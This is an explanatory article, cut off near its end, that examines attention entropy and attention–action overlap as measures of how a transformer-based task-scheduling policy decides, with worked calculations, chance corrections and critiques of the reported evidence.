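# Attention entropy and attention–action overlap as global measures of how a learned policy decides

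## How attention works in a policy network, and the two measures proposed

Attention entropy and attention–action overlap are two statistics that describe a neural network as it makes a series of decisions. At each step, the network picks one or more items from a set, such as tasks waiting for a processor. Before it picks, a component called attention gives each item a weight. Attention entropy measures how widely the weights are spread. It is zero when one item has all the weight and largest when all items share it equally. Attention–action overlap measures how often the most heavily weighted items are also the ones the network picks. In *TempoNet*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) average both over a whole run and propose the averages as global measures, which describe how the network behaves across situations rather than how it reached one decision.

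The two measures are appealing because nobody can read a trained network's decision rule off its parameters, and they take almost no extra computation, since the network already computes the attention weights. Whether they are evidence about the network's decisions depends on what the attention weights do inside it.

### From scores to a weighted sum

A network with attention represents each item as a vector (a list of numbers), called a token. In a language model, the tokens represent words or pieces of words. In the scheduling network of *Minimizing the Weighted Number of Tardy Jobs* (2025), they represent jobs, and the order in which the jobs enter the attention layer does not affect the result. Attention began as an extension of translation networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then introduced the transformer, which relies on attention alone to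 relate tokens to one another.

The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes the query as a request for information. The network compares the query with the keys of the other tokens, and those tokens pass on their values.

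Suppose a token R has the query (1, 1, 1, 1) and reads from three tokens A, B and C, whose keys are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). (R would normally read from itself too, but this example omits that.) Multiplying the query by each key entry by entry and adding up the results gives 4, 2 and 0. Vaswani and colleagues divide these sums by the square root of the number of entries in the key, because they suspected that long vectors would otherwise produce scores too large for training to work well. Here the keys have four entries, so dividing by 2 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, then divides each result by their total, 11.11, to produce attention weights of 0.67 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.09 for C.

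Let the values be (10, 0) for A, (0, 10) for B and (10, 10) for C. The output for R is their weighted sum, (7.6, 3.3). The operation blends all three values instead of selecting A's. A token with a small weight can still matter if its value is large. If C's value were (100, 100), C would contribute (9, 9) to the sum, more than A does.

People have nonetheless read attention weights as a ranking of importance from early on. Brauwers and Frasincar call each weight a "direct indication of how important each feature vector is" relative to the others, and Vaswani and colleagues wrote that attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit of their design.

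### Heads, layers and the residual connection

An attention head consists of one set of query, key and value matrices. A transformer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so a token can put most of its weight on one token in one head and on a different token in another. Reporting a single set of attention weights for the whole network therefore requires choosing how to combine the heads.

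As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the network then sums the outputs of the heads and adds the result to the token's existing vector, a step called the residual connection. If R's own vector was (3, 1) and the example's head was the only one, R now holds (10.6, 4.3), which includes the (3, 1) it had before attention. A feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately, then computes another vector and adds it in the same way. Attention and the feed-forward block together form a layer. A transformer stacks several layers, so by the second layer the vector at A's position already contains information from B and C.

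Because each component's output is added to the others, Ferrando and colleagues can write a language model's output scores as a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the token's original vector. So a large part of an output can come from terms that a given layer's attention weights don't multiply.

### Policies and Q-scores

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. The rule may specify a single action or, as *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) notes, assign each action a probability. One way to obtain a policy is to learn Q-scores, which estimate the future reward that will follow from taking each action now. Once the estimates are good, the agent can take the action with the highest Q-score in every state, which is how *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and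 Atari Games* (2025) defines the optimal policy.

In deep Q-learning, the method used in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), a neural network produces the Q-scores. The agent stores its actions and their results, and training draws random samples from this store. For each sample, training moves the network's Q-score towards the reward the agent received plus the highest Q-score available in the next state, slightly discounted. This target doesn't include attention, so training shapes the attention weights only as far as they help to get the Q-scores right.

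### TempoNet

The scheduler of Fu and colleagues decides which waiting task a processor should run at each clock tick. It gains one point when a task finishes and loses one when a task misses its deadline. It mainly observes each task's slack, which is the time left until the deadline minus the work still to do. Suppose two tasks arrive together at time 0, one with 1 unit of work due at time 100 and the other with 2 units due at time 2.2. Their slacks are 99 and 0.2. Running the shortest task first finishes the second task at time 3, after its deadline, while running the task with the least slack first meets both deadlines.

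TempoNet sorts each task's slack into bins (128 in the best-performing settings) and learns a vector for each bin. This vector serves as the task's token, and designers can add the remaining work and an identifier to it. An extra token, at index 0, represents leaving the processor idle. The tokens pass through a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer. Fu and colleagues chose this size by trial. The scheduler met 76.2% of deadlines with one layer, 85.0% with two and 86.1% with three, but the third layer added 0.2 milliseconds to each decision. A final projection turns the tokens' vectors into one Q-score per token, and the processor runs the task with the highest score. With several processors, the scheduler assigns tasks in descending order of score until every processor has work.

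The network uses sparse attention to save time. It divides the tokens into blocks and keeps only the few highest scores in each block, so most tokens get a weight of exactly zero whatever the policy has learned.

In the paper's tests, the attention-based scheduler met 79.0% of deadlines on a standard overloaded set of three tasks, compared with 71.4% for a plain network also trained by deep Q-learning and 11.7% for the classical rule of running the task with the earliest deadline.

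### The two measures

Write a(t, i) for the attention weight of token i at decision step t. An appendix to *TempoNet* defines the entropy of one step, for a step with N available tasks, as

H(t) = −Σ a(t, i) log a(t, i), summed over the tokens i = 1, …, N,

and the run-averaged entropy, for a run of T steps, as

H̄ = (1/T) Σ H(t), summed over the steps t = 1, …, T.

With natural logarithms, the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of 0.83. The maximum for three tokens is ln 3, or 1.10. If the weights at the next step are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, that step has an entropy of 0.11, and the average over the two steps is 0.47.

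For the overlap (Fu and colleagues call it alignment), let Top(t, k) be the k tokens with the largest weights at step t and let A(t) be the set of tokens the policy picks. Then

overlap(t, k) = |Top(t, k) ∩ A(t)| / min(k, |A(t)|),

where the bars count the members of a set, and the run-level figure is again the average over all steps. Say two processors are free and the policy picks A and C. The two most attended tokens are A and B, so the overlap for k = 2 is one half. For k = 1 only A counts, the policy did pick A, and the overlap is 1. The same decision gives a middling or a perfect result depending on k.

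The main text has a simpler version for one processor, the top-1 overlap, which is the share of steps at which the most attended token is the chosen action. Every token has its own query and therefore its own row of attention weights. The appendix does not specify which row to use, but the main text specifies the row of token 0 in the final layer. Fu and colleagues do not state how they merge the four heads into one row. With 600 tasks, two layers and four heads, the network has about 2.9 million attention weights at each step, counting those that sparsification sets to zero. The two measures use at most 2,404 of them, one row of 601 from each of the four heads.

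The paper calls token 0 the "idle token" in one place and the "decision token" in another, and the difference affects how much its attention weights can explain. If each Q-score comes from its own token's final vector, as the phrase "per-token Q-scores" suggests, then token 0's final-layer attention weights affect only the Q-score for idling. They could influence whether the scheduler works or idles, but not which task it prefers. The printed dimensions of the projection matrix would better fit a design that computes every score from a single vector. If that vector is token 0's, the weights would affect the whole decision. The equations do not settle which design the scheduler uses.

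### The case for calling them global

Fu and colleagues argue that an average over an entire run reflects what the network does persistently, whereas at a single step the most attended token and the chosen one may coincide by accident. Low average entropy then shows that the network keeps concentrating its attention on a few tokens, and high overlap shows that its attention regularly falls on the tokens the policy then chooses. They also argue that, in the limit, sharpening a softmax puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token, so overlap reaches one if the same scores also pick the action. They expect both measures to correlate with success at meeting deadlines.

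Averaging over thousands of decisions removes one-off coincidences, and the resulting statistic describes a whole run, which a heat map of one decision cannot do. However, no amount of averaging removes a coincidence that recurs at every step.

### The reported evidence

The reported values of the two measures come from a stress test in another appendix. Fu and colleagues loaded the scheduler with 600 active tasks and about 25% more work than the processors could handle, and injected ten short urgent tasks every 20 milliseconds. They then repeated the test with two fixes that act while the scheduler runs. The figure for deadlines met under normal load follows from their statement that the stress test lowered the share of deadlines met by about 18 percentage points.

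| Condition | Top-1 overlap | Mean entropy | Deadlines met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 0.92 | 0.14 | about 89% |
| Overload with bursts | 0.79 | 0.31 | 71.3% |
| Overload with bursts, both fixes on | 0.86 | 0.20 | 76.8% |

Across the three rows, the scheduler meets more deadlines where overlap is higher and entropy is lower, as the authors would hope. But three conditions are very few, and the load changes along with everything else between the first and the second. In the third row, one of the fixes halves the share of each block that the sparse attention keeps, from 10% to 5%. Letting fewer tokens receive any weight tends to lower entropy by itself, so the fall from 0.31 to 0.20 need not reflect any recovery in how the policy decides.

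Fu and colleagues also misread the rise in entropy from 0.14 to 0.31 as a sign that the network attends "more narrowly" to the most urgent tasks during bursts. By their definition, a rise in entropy means that the weights have spread out. A burst creates many urgent tasks at once, so attention could still be confined to urgent tasks while spreading over more of them. Entropy cannot confirm this, because it is calculated only from the sizes of the weights, not from which tasks they belong to.

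The most striking figure in the paper is a correlation of 0.98 between attention weights and "task criticality". It appears in a single sentence, without a formula for criticality or a sample size, and the title of the accompanying plot has "task deadlines" in place of criticality. Even if it is accurate, it relates the weights to a property of the input. The tokens consist largely of slack, which already encodes urgency, so it would be no great surprise for the weights to track urgency whether or not they went on to affect the choice. (The captions of two unrelated appendix figures, on decision time and on hyperparameters, still call their data synthetic or illustrative and ask for measured values in their place.)

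The best evidence in *TempoNet* about the policy as a whole comes from a simple priority rule, not from attention. Fu and colleagues searched for a rule that would imitate the scheduler and found one that gives a weight of 0.73 to low slack and 0.27 to little remaining work. On industrial workloads with 600 tasks, it reproduces 91% of the scheduler's choices, compared with 68% for the earliest-deadline rule and 71% for the shortest-task rule. When they introduce this result, they call explanations from attention "local", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier appendix.

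### What has to be true for the measures to work

Low entropy and high overlap show how a policy decides only if four conditions hold. First, the entropy must measure concentration correctly, which depends on the choice of row, how the heads are merged, the number of tokens, and the zeros that sparse attention produces by design. Second, the overlap must exceed what would occur anyway, for instance because urgent tasks attract both attention and high Q-scores, or because k is large relative to the number of tasks. Third, the attention must influence the action, so that different weights would have led to different picks. Otherwise, attention could at most accompany the decision, and an explanation based on it would be plausible but not faithful to how the network reached the decision. Fourth, the average must describe the whole policy. A mean entropy of 0.47 can come from a scheduler that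 always attends in much the same way or from one that alternates between broad and sharp attention, and a run with few bursts contains little information about what the policy does in a burst.

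## What attention entropy measures

The exponential of attention entropy, exp(H), is easier to interpret than the entropy H itself. It gives the effective number of tokens, which is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. If k tokens share all the weight equally, H is ln k and exp(H) is k. The effective number is 2.3 for the earlier weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and 1.1 for weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With N tokens, the effective number lies between 1 and N, so the entropy lies between 0 and ln N.

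### What a low value guarantees

If entropy is low, one token must have a large weight. Entropy is the average of ln(1/a) over the tokens, counting each token in proportion to its weight a. The token with the largest weight has the smallest ln(1/a), and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. So H is at least ln(1/a_max), where a_max is the largest weight, which rearranges to

a_max ≥ exp(−H).

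At H = 0.5, the largest weight is at least 0.80, and it equals 0.80 when a single second token has the other 0.20. The general bound, exp(−H), gives only 0.61. That bound is exact only when every token with any weight has the same weight, which is impossible here because exp(0.5) is 1.65, not a whole number. If the remainder is spread evenly over 599 other tokens instead, the largest weight is 0.95.

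High entropy gives no such guarantee in the other direction. Suppose one task has half the weight and 599 others share the rest equally. The entropy is 3.89 and the effective number is 49, yet the top task has 599 times the weight of any other. Anyone who wants to know the largest weight should therefore report it directly. (It also has an entropy of its own. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes Rényi entropy, a family of measures that emphasise large probabilities more as a parameter called the order increases. At infinite order, Rényi entropy is exactly −ln a_max.)

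The bound also holds for averages over a run, because exp(−H) is a convex function of H. Fu and colleagues report a run-averaged entropy of 0.14 under normal load and 0.31 under overload, which means the largest weight averaged at least 0.87 and 0.73, respectively. Taken at face value, both entropies indicate very concentrated attention, but several things can change entropy without changing how the scheduler ranks tasks.

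### The number of tokens

Tasks arrive and finish during a run, so N changes from step to step. Language models have the same problem, because each new token can attend to a longer text than the one before. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, study language models that learn mathematical reasoning by reinforcement learning, and they define four versions of attention entropy:

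- Raw entropy is the ordinary H.
- Normalised entropy is H divided by ln N, so it runs from 0 to 1.
- Top-k entropy keeps the k largest weights, rescales them to sum to one and takes the entropy of those.
- Fixed-position entropy does the same with the first 256 positions in the text.

These versions can move in opposite directions. Suppose three urgent tasks each have a weight of 0.3, and the other waiting tasks share the remaining 0.1 equally.

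| Version | 10 tasks waiting | 600 tasks waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Raw entropy | 1.51 | 1.95 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Top-3 entropy | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Attention to the urgent tasks is the same in both columns. Raw entropy rises because the last tenth of the weight spreads over more tasks, while normalised entropy falls because ln N grows faster than H. Top-3 entropy does not change, but only because k equals the number of urgent tasks, and it would also be unchanged if the three tasks had weights of 0.1 each instead of 0.3. The fixed window suits text because text has an order, but a scheduler that treats its tasks as an unordered set has no "first 256" unless someone sorts them.

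The choice between raw and normalised entropy can change a study's conclusions. Li and colleagues asked whether tokens with low attention entropy attend to nearby or distant text. The low-entropy tokens attended slightly further away with normalised entropy, but the high-entropy tokens did with raw entropy, partly because raw entropy can reach higher values late in a text, where there is more distant text to attend to. Under every version of entropy they tried, though, fewer positions accounted for a given share of the attention from low-entropy tokens, which is the property entropy is supposed to capture.

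Attention entropy also depends on which tokens are included. Fu and colleagues include the idle token when they define entropy in the main text, but in the appendix they sum over the available tasks only. If the idle token has a weight of 0.9 and two tasks have 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.39 with the idle token and 0.69 without it, once the two task weights are rescaled to sum to one.

### Why softmax spreads out

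In the table, the three urgent tasks kept their weights as the queue grew. A real softmax would have trouble doing that. Softmax gives a score that is higher by δ a weight e^δ times as large, so if no two scores differ by more than δ, the largest weight is at most e^δ times the smallest. The smallest of n weights can't exceed 1/n, so no weight can exceed e^δ/n. For a fixed δ, every weight therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves this, along with the matching lower bound of e^(−δ)/n. The upper bound also means that entropy is at least ln n − δ.

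They also measured δ, the gap between the highest and lowest scores, in Gemma 2B, a language model from Google. On about 4,000 tokens of code, it averaged 5.69 across the attention heads. In a scheduler with that gap, suppose one task has the top score and all the others have the bottom score. With 10 tasks, the top task gets a weight of 0.97 and the entropy is 0.20. With 600 tasks, it gets 0.33 and the entropy is 4.9. The top and bottom scores are the same in both cases, and the same task ranks first.

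Veličković and colleagues extend the result to whole transformers whose input tokens come from a finite set. They also trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp on sets of that size but drifted towards uniform as they repeatedly doubled the number of items. A network can delay this by learning larger scores. Some of Gemma's heads had gaps between scores as wide as 14.78, and with a gap that wide the theorem doesn't limit sharpness at 4,000 tokens. It therefore doesn't rule out the low entropies that Fu and colleagues report with 600 tasks. It does mean that a policy tested on longer queues than it trained on will tend to show higher entropy, even if it still prefers the same tasks.

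### Sparse attention

The scheduler's sparse attention instead lowers entropy. Fu and colleagues set the block size to the square root of the number of tasks, rounded up. For up to 100 tasks, they keep a tenth of the scores in each block, rounded down but with a minimum of one, which always works out to one score per block. Leaving the idle token aside, 100 tasks make ten blocks of ten. If each query keeps its best score from every block, only ten tasks can have weight, so the maximum entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, compared with ln 100, or 4.61, without pruning.

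Pruning can greatly change the entropy for a particular set of scores. Suppose one of the 100 tasks has half the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, for an entropy of 2.99. Pruning leaves that task and nine others. After rescaling, the top task has a weight of 0.92 and the entropy is 0.47, although the scores themselves haven't changed.

Above 100 tasks, a different formula applies. With 101 tasks, the blocks have 11 tasks each and the scheduler keeps four scores per block, so up to 38 tasks can have nonzero weight. This raises the entropy ceiling from 2.30 at 100 tasks to 3.64 at 101.

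All of these figures assume that a query keeps scores from every block, but the paper is inconsistent about this. One sentence could mean that a query keeps scores from only one corresponding block. With up to 100 tasks, each query would then attend to exactly one task, and entropy would be zero whatever the network had learned. Another passage describes full attention among tasks with similar deadlines. That would let a query attend to about 20 of 100 tasks before counting any others, so the maximum entropy would be at least 3.00. Interpreting a reported entropy from this scheduler requires knowing which version the code implements.

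### Averaging over heads

If four heads each put all their weight on a different task, every head has zero entropy, so the mean of the four entropies is 0. Averaging the weights first gives each of the four tasks a weight of 0.25, and the entropy of that average is ln 4, or 1.39. The entropy of the averaged weights is never lower than the mean of the entropies, and with four heads the difference is at most 1.39. The difference is zero only when all the heads have identical weights.

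Li and colleagues average the attention weights over the heads of one layer and then take the entropy. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2023) takes the entropy of each head first and then averages. Fu and colleagues don't state which order they used, and the two results could differ by about ten times their figure of 0.14. If they averaged the weights first, an entropy of 0.14 means that the heads put most of their attention on the same task. If they averaged the entropies, each of the four heads could have focused on a different task at every step.

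The simplest fix is to report both figures, since the difference between them shows how far the heads disagree.

### Low entropy and unstable training

Fu and colleagues treat low entropy as a good sign, but engineers who train transformers have often treated it as a warning. Zhai and colleagues tracked attention entropy while training an image classifier. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged. They called this entropy collapse.

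They also tested whether sharper attention causes unstable training or only results from it, by making all the attention scores ten times larger partway through training. When they did this early, at epoch 10, entropy dropped to near zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the network recovered but ended with lower accuracy than an unmodified one. This is decent evidence that oversized scores cause instability, but it doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because multiplying the scores also changes how strongly each training step affects the network. Their remedy was to control the size of the network's weight matrices. All eight training configurations they tested converged with this remedy, including seven that had diverged without it.

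Later work found something similar in networks that, like the scheduler, estimate Q-scores. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) enlarged a transformer from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters and trained it on simulated robot tasks. Attention entropy fell as the network grew, and on one group of five tasks the success rate fell from 46% to 6%. They then added a term to the training objective that steers entropy towards a chosen target, with separate controls for each layer and for the token that produces the Q-score. With the full method, the largest network did 43% better than the smallest. Higher entropy isn't always better either, since pushing it upwards without a target worked significantly worse than steering it.

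This counts against using low entropy as a sign of a good policy, but it doesn't show that the scheduler's low entropy is harmful, since only a few tasks may matter at a given moment. *SSA* (2025) shows that unusually large inputs can also lower entropy by making softmax collapse onto a single token, whether or not that token matters to the task. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes a modified attention mechanism that improved performance while entropy stayed low in the same layers, so performance can change without entropy changing.

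When Li and colleagues trained language models only on the 20% of tokens with the highest attention entropy, five of eight runs collapsed. Training on the lowest 20% was stable, but performance levelled off early on harder problems. They compared tokens within one model rather than whole networks, so this doesn't contradict the other results. It does show that no single rule about which entropy values are healthy applies in every setting.

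### Attention entropy and action entropy

In reinforcement learning, "entropy" usually means the entropy of the policy's action distribution. If the policy picks action x with probability π(x) in the current state, action entropy is −Σ π(x) ln π(x), summed over the actions. It measures how random the choice is, whereas attention entropy measures how widely the network gathers information before choosing. "Entropy collapse" also has two meanings. Taricco uses it in the action sense, for language models whose choice of the next token becomes too predictable.

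If three waiting tasks each have an attention weight of one third, attention entropy is at its maximum, 1.10. If their Q-scores are 5, 2 and 1, a scheduler that takes the highest score picks the first task every time, so its action entropy is zero. If the attention weights are instead 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, but the later parts of the network give all three tasks the same probability of being chosen, attention entropy is 0.11 and action entropy is 1.10.

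After training, the scheduler of Fu and colleagues always takes the action with the highest Q-score, so its action entropy is zero at every step (barring ties), whether attention is sharp or diffuse. During training, it also picks actions at random, eventually 5% of the time. With one processor and 601 possible actions, this 5% rate alone produces an action entropy of about 0.52, regardless of the attention weights.

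The two entropies also diverge in trained language models. Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 between them across 97,995 tokens. Words such as "Maybe" and "Wait" were often hard to predict even though attention was concentrated, while "divide" and "minus" were often easy to predict even though attention was diffuse. Low attention entropy is therefore not evidence that a policy is confident.

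### What the measure is good for

Attention entropy works well for detecting changes in attention. Engineers can track it throughout training, and a sudden drop can alert them to a problem before they know its cause. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside attention scores among the quantities researchers use to diagnose training.

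Attention entropy can also help explain a change if everything else stays fixed. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) trained the same small image classifier with two different recipes. They divided every image into 64 patches, so N never changed, and calculated normalised entropy separately for each head. The newer recipe produced more concentrated attention in the early layers. Entropy doesn't show whether a head attends to nearby or distant patches, so they also measured how far away the attended patches were. They then added and removed parts of the recipe one at a time, and traced the shift towards nearby patches to a technique that pastes a piece of one training image into another.

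An engineer could apply the same approach to a scheduler by saving a few thousand queues, running two checkpoints (saved versions of the network from different points in training) on them, and comparing entropy head by head with the same pruning. A large difference would show that the network had changed how it spreads its attention, but attention could also change without affecting the entropy, for example if weight moved from the most urgent task to the least urgent.

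## What attention–action overlap measures

Attention–action overlap depends on which tasks have the largest weights, not on how large those weights are, so it can change while entropy stays the same. A top task with a weight of 0.98 counts the same as one with 0.21 when four others have just under 0.20 each. This avoids one of entropy's problems, since a longer queue can flatten the weights without changing their order.

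### One step, worked through

Suppose a vehicle's controller has two free processors and five waiting tasks.

| Task | Attention weight | Picked? |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 0.40 | yes |
| Radar | 0.25 | no |
| Steering | 0.20 | yes |
| Display | 0.10 | no |
| Logging | 0.05 | no |

The overlap is 1 for k = 1 and 1/2 for k = 2, as in the earlier example with two processors. The drop occurs here because the policy did not pick Radar. For k = 3, the inspected tasks include both picks, so the overlap is 2/2, or 1 again.

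The result falls and then rises because the denominator, min(k, |A(t)|), switches from k to the number of picks, |A(t)|. When k is smaller than the number of picks, overlap is the share of inspected tasks that the policy picked. When k is larger, it is the share of picks that are among the inspected tasks. The two shares are equal when k equals the number of picks, so that is the most natural choice of k. If k is fixed while the number of free processors varies, an average over a run mixes the two shares.

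A large k also makes a high overlap more likely. At k = 5, the controller's overlap is 1 whatever the weights are. Sparse attention also complicates the measure, because if only ten tasks have nonzero weights, the top 20 includes ten that tie at zero.

### The overlap expected by chance

Suppose attention has nothing to do with the choice, and every set of m tokens out of N is equally likely to be the chosen set. Each of the k inspected tokens then has a probability of m/N of being among the chosen ones, so the expected number of shared tokens is km/N. Dividing by min(k, m) gives the expected overlap. Since km is the smaller of the two numbers times the larger, the smaller cancels, and the chance level is

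max(k, m)/N.

When k is no larger than m, the overlap expected by chance is 0.2 if the policy chooses one of five tasks, 0.8 if it chooses eight of ten, and about 0.013 if it chooses eight of 600. A raw overlap of 0.8 is therefore no better than chance with ten tasks but far above chance with 600.

Researchers who compare image classifiers have the same difficulty, because two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement. The same correction works for overlap:

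corrected overlap = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

The corrected overlap is 0 at the chance level, 1 when overlap is complete, and negative when overlap is below chance. The observed values below are invented to show how much the correction can matter.

| Case | Chance | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chosen among 10, k = 8 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 1 chosen among 5, k = 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
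| 8 chosen among 600, k = 8 | 0.013 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The correction reverses the order of the three cases. The overlap in the first case had to be at least 0.75, because any two sets of eight tasks drawn from the same ten share at least six.

N and m vary over a run, so it is best to average the observed overlap and the chance level separately, then apply the correction once. Correcting each step first fails whenever the scheduler runs every waiting task, because the chance level is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. The measure in *Beyond accuracy* has the same problem. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that this measure is undefined for two classifiers that never make a mistake.

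The formula max(k, m)/N also assumes that all tokens are equally likely to be chosen, which is doubtful when one of them stands for idling. Fu and colleagues include the idle token in their top-1 overlap. Suppose a scheduler with five tasks idles at half of all steps, and the idle token is independently the most attended at half of them. If the other actions and the other most-attended tokens are spread evenly over the tasks, action and attention agree by chance at 30% of steps, compared with the 17% the formula gives for six tokens. Shuffling the actions among steps with the same waiting tasks would give a better estimate of chance agreement.

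Neither correction changes the overlaps that Fu and colleagues report by much. With 600 tasks and eight processors, the setting they use in several other tests, an overlap of 0.92 is still 0.92 after correction. Attention and choice are clearly associated in their scheduler, so the important question is why they are associated.

### A shared cause

Urgency can drive both attention and action. Suppose the most urgent task gets the most attention in 90% of steps and the policy picks it in 90% of steps, with the two independent in any given situation. Attention and action then both land on the most urgent task in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of steps, although neither influences the other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for two independent language models that are each right 90% of the time. With five tasks, the overlap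 is still about 0.77 after correcting for a chance level of 0.2, because the correction removes only the agreement that random choices would produce.

In Fu and colleagues' scheduler, both the slack-based tokens and the grouping of tasks by deadline could produce this kind of agreement. Fu and colleagues also write that the reward leads the policy to favour urgent tasks, much as the earliest-deadline rule does. In one variant, they first trained the network to imitate that rule, which reduced the training needed to meet 85% of deadlines from 92 episodes to 51.

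A stricter correction would treat the most urgent task as the "right answer" and test whether attention and action depart from it at the same steps. This follows Geirhos and colleagues, who look for shared errors. If attention and action each match the most urgent task in 90% of steps and depart from it independently, they would both match it or both depart from it in 82% of steps.

Even agreement beyond that level may not mean that attention and action influence each other. Suppose half the situations are clear-cut, and attention and action both follow urgency every time. In the other half, each follows it 80% of the time, independently. Each still follows urgency 90% of the time overall, but they now fall in the same category in 84% of steps, for a corrected score of 0.11. The difficulty of the situation is a shared cause, in addition to urgency. Geirhos and colleagues point out more generally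 that a correlation may arise through other variables, and that similar outputs are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy.

The stricter score can also be low just because attention and the policy follow urgency at different rates. If attention follows urgency in 98% of steps and the policy does in 80%, they must differ in at least 18% of steps, and the score cannot exceed 0.15.

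### Comparison with a simple rule

A more practical test is to compare how well attention and a simple rule predict the policy's choices. If the rule predicts them equally well, the overlap adds little evidence that attention matters. The informative steps are those where the policy departs from the rule, because attention that only tracks the rule will predict the wrong choice there.

The reported figures illustrate this, although they come from different workloads and may count choices differently. Fu and colleagues' scheduler agrees with the earliest-deadline rule in 68% of cases, so it would depart from the rule in 320 of 1,000 decisions. If attention always fell on the task with the earliest deadline, the overlap would be 0.68 overall and zero on those 320. An overlap of 0.92 across all 1,000 decisions would mean 920 matches, at least 240 of them among the departures. Attention would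 then contain information about the choice that deadlines alone do not.

But the rule that combines slack with remaining work reproduces 91% of the scheduler's choices without using attention. In 1,000 decisions, the rule would miss 90. An overlap of 0.92 allows 80 mismatches between attention and choice, so attention might match the choice in as few as 10 of those 90 decisions. Almost all of the overlap could come from attention and choice both following slack and remaining work. The comparison should therefore use the best simple rule, since a weak one makes attention look more informative than it is.

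Fu and colleagues don't report overlap on the steps where their scheduler departs from either rule. High overlap on those steps would show that the rule isn't the only thing linking attention to choice. Attention and choice could still share some other cause, which only an intervention on the attention weights could rule out.

### Weights without a sign

An attention weight is never negative, but attending to a token can raise or lower the score of any given action, depending on how later parts of the network use the token's contribution. For example, a scheduler could attend to a long task and lower the score for running it while shorter tasks are waiting.

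Language models contain attention heads that work this way. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one in GPT-2 Small. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the network raise the score of "love" as the next word. The head attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues used the head's matrices to calculate how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change the scores. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most.

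In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found a similar head in each of three Pythia models, which are open language models. Their test sentences resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In the smallest model, the head put 93% of its attention on the second "John" and lowered John's score. On average, the model scored the right name 3.79 higher than the repeated one, and this gap shrank by 2.66 when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's output with an average from other positions and sentences. The head's attention is concentrated and it strongly influences the decision, yet its top-1 overlap with the chosen name would be close to zero. The corresponding heads in the two larger models put 34% and 53% of their attention on the repeated name, and replacing their outputs also weakened the preference for the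 right one.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how common the problem is by removing or masking the most attended part of an input and checking whether the model became less confident in its prediction. If the model became more confident, the most attended part had counted against the prediction. This happened in 31% of cases for models that rate Yelp reviews, 28% for models that sort news articles by topic and 40% for models that answer questions about images.

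Liu and colleagues then multiplied each weight by its gradient, which measures how the prediction would change if the weight increased slightly. Choosing the top input by this product cut the three rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. They attribute much of the improvement to the gradient's sign, but using only its size helped at least as much. The rates were 15%, 7% and 25% with only the size, and 16%, 18% and 27% with only the sign. Raw attention therefore seems to lack a sign here and also to sometimes rank an input first that has little effect in either direction.

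Attention can also be nearly the same whether or not the model chooses the attended item. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a test in which a language model was told not to use a particular word. On the prompts that most strongly favoured that word, its mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model used the word and 1.2% when it avoided it. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide differences in individual heads, but so could an overlap calculated from similarly averaged weights.

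### Actions that are not tokens

Attention–action overlap can be measured only when the policy's actions are among the tokens it attends to. This is true of a scheduler that attends to tasks and picks one, but not of a robot that sets motor speeds or a game-playing agent that moves a joystick. "Turn left" isn't a region of the screen, so no attention weight on the screen corresponds to it. In a language model, the next word may or may not already appear in the text, so the condition holds only some of the time.

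Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, measured a different kind of overlap for a simulated car whose actions are a speed and a steering angle. They trained an additional network to produce a mask over the camera image. The mask had to hide as much of the image as possible while leaving the car's actions nearly unchanged. They then marked by hand the parts of the road they considered relevant, the right edge line and the dashed centre line, and calculated two rates:

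- The feature overlapping rate is the share of the relevant area that the mask keeps.
- The background elimination rate is the share of the background that the mask hides.

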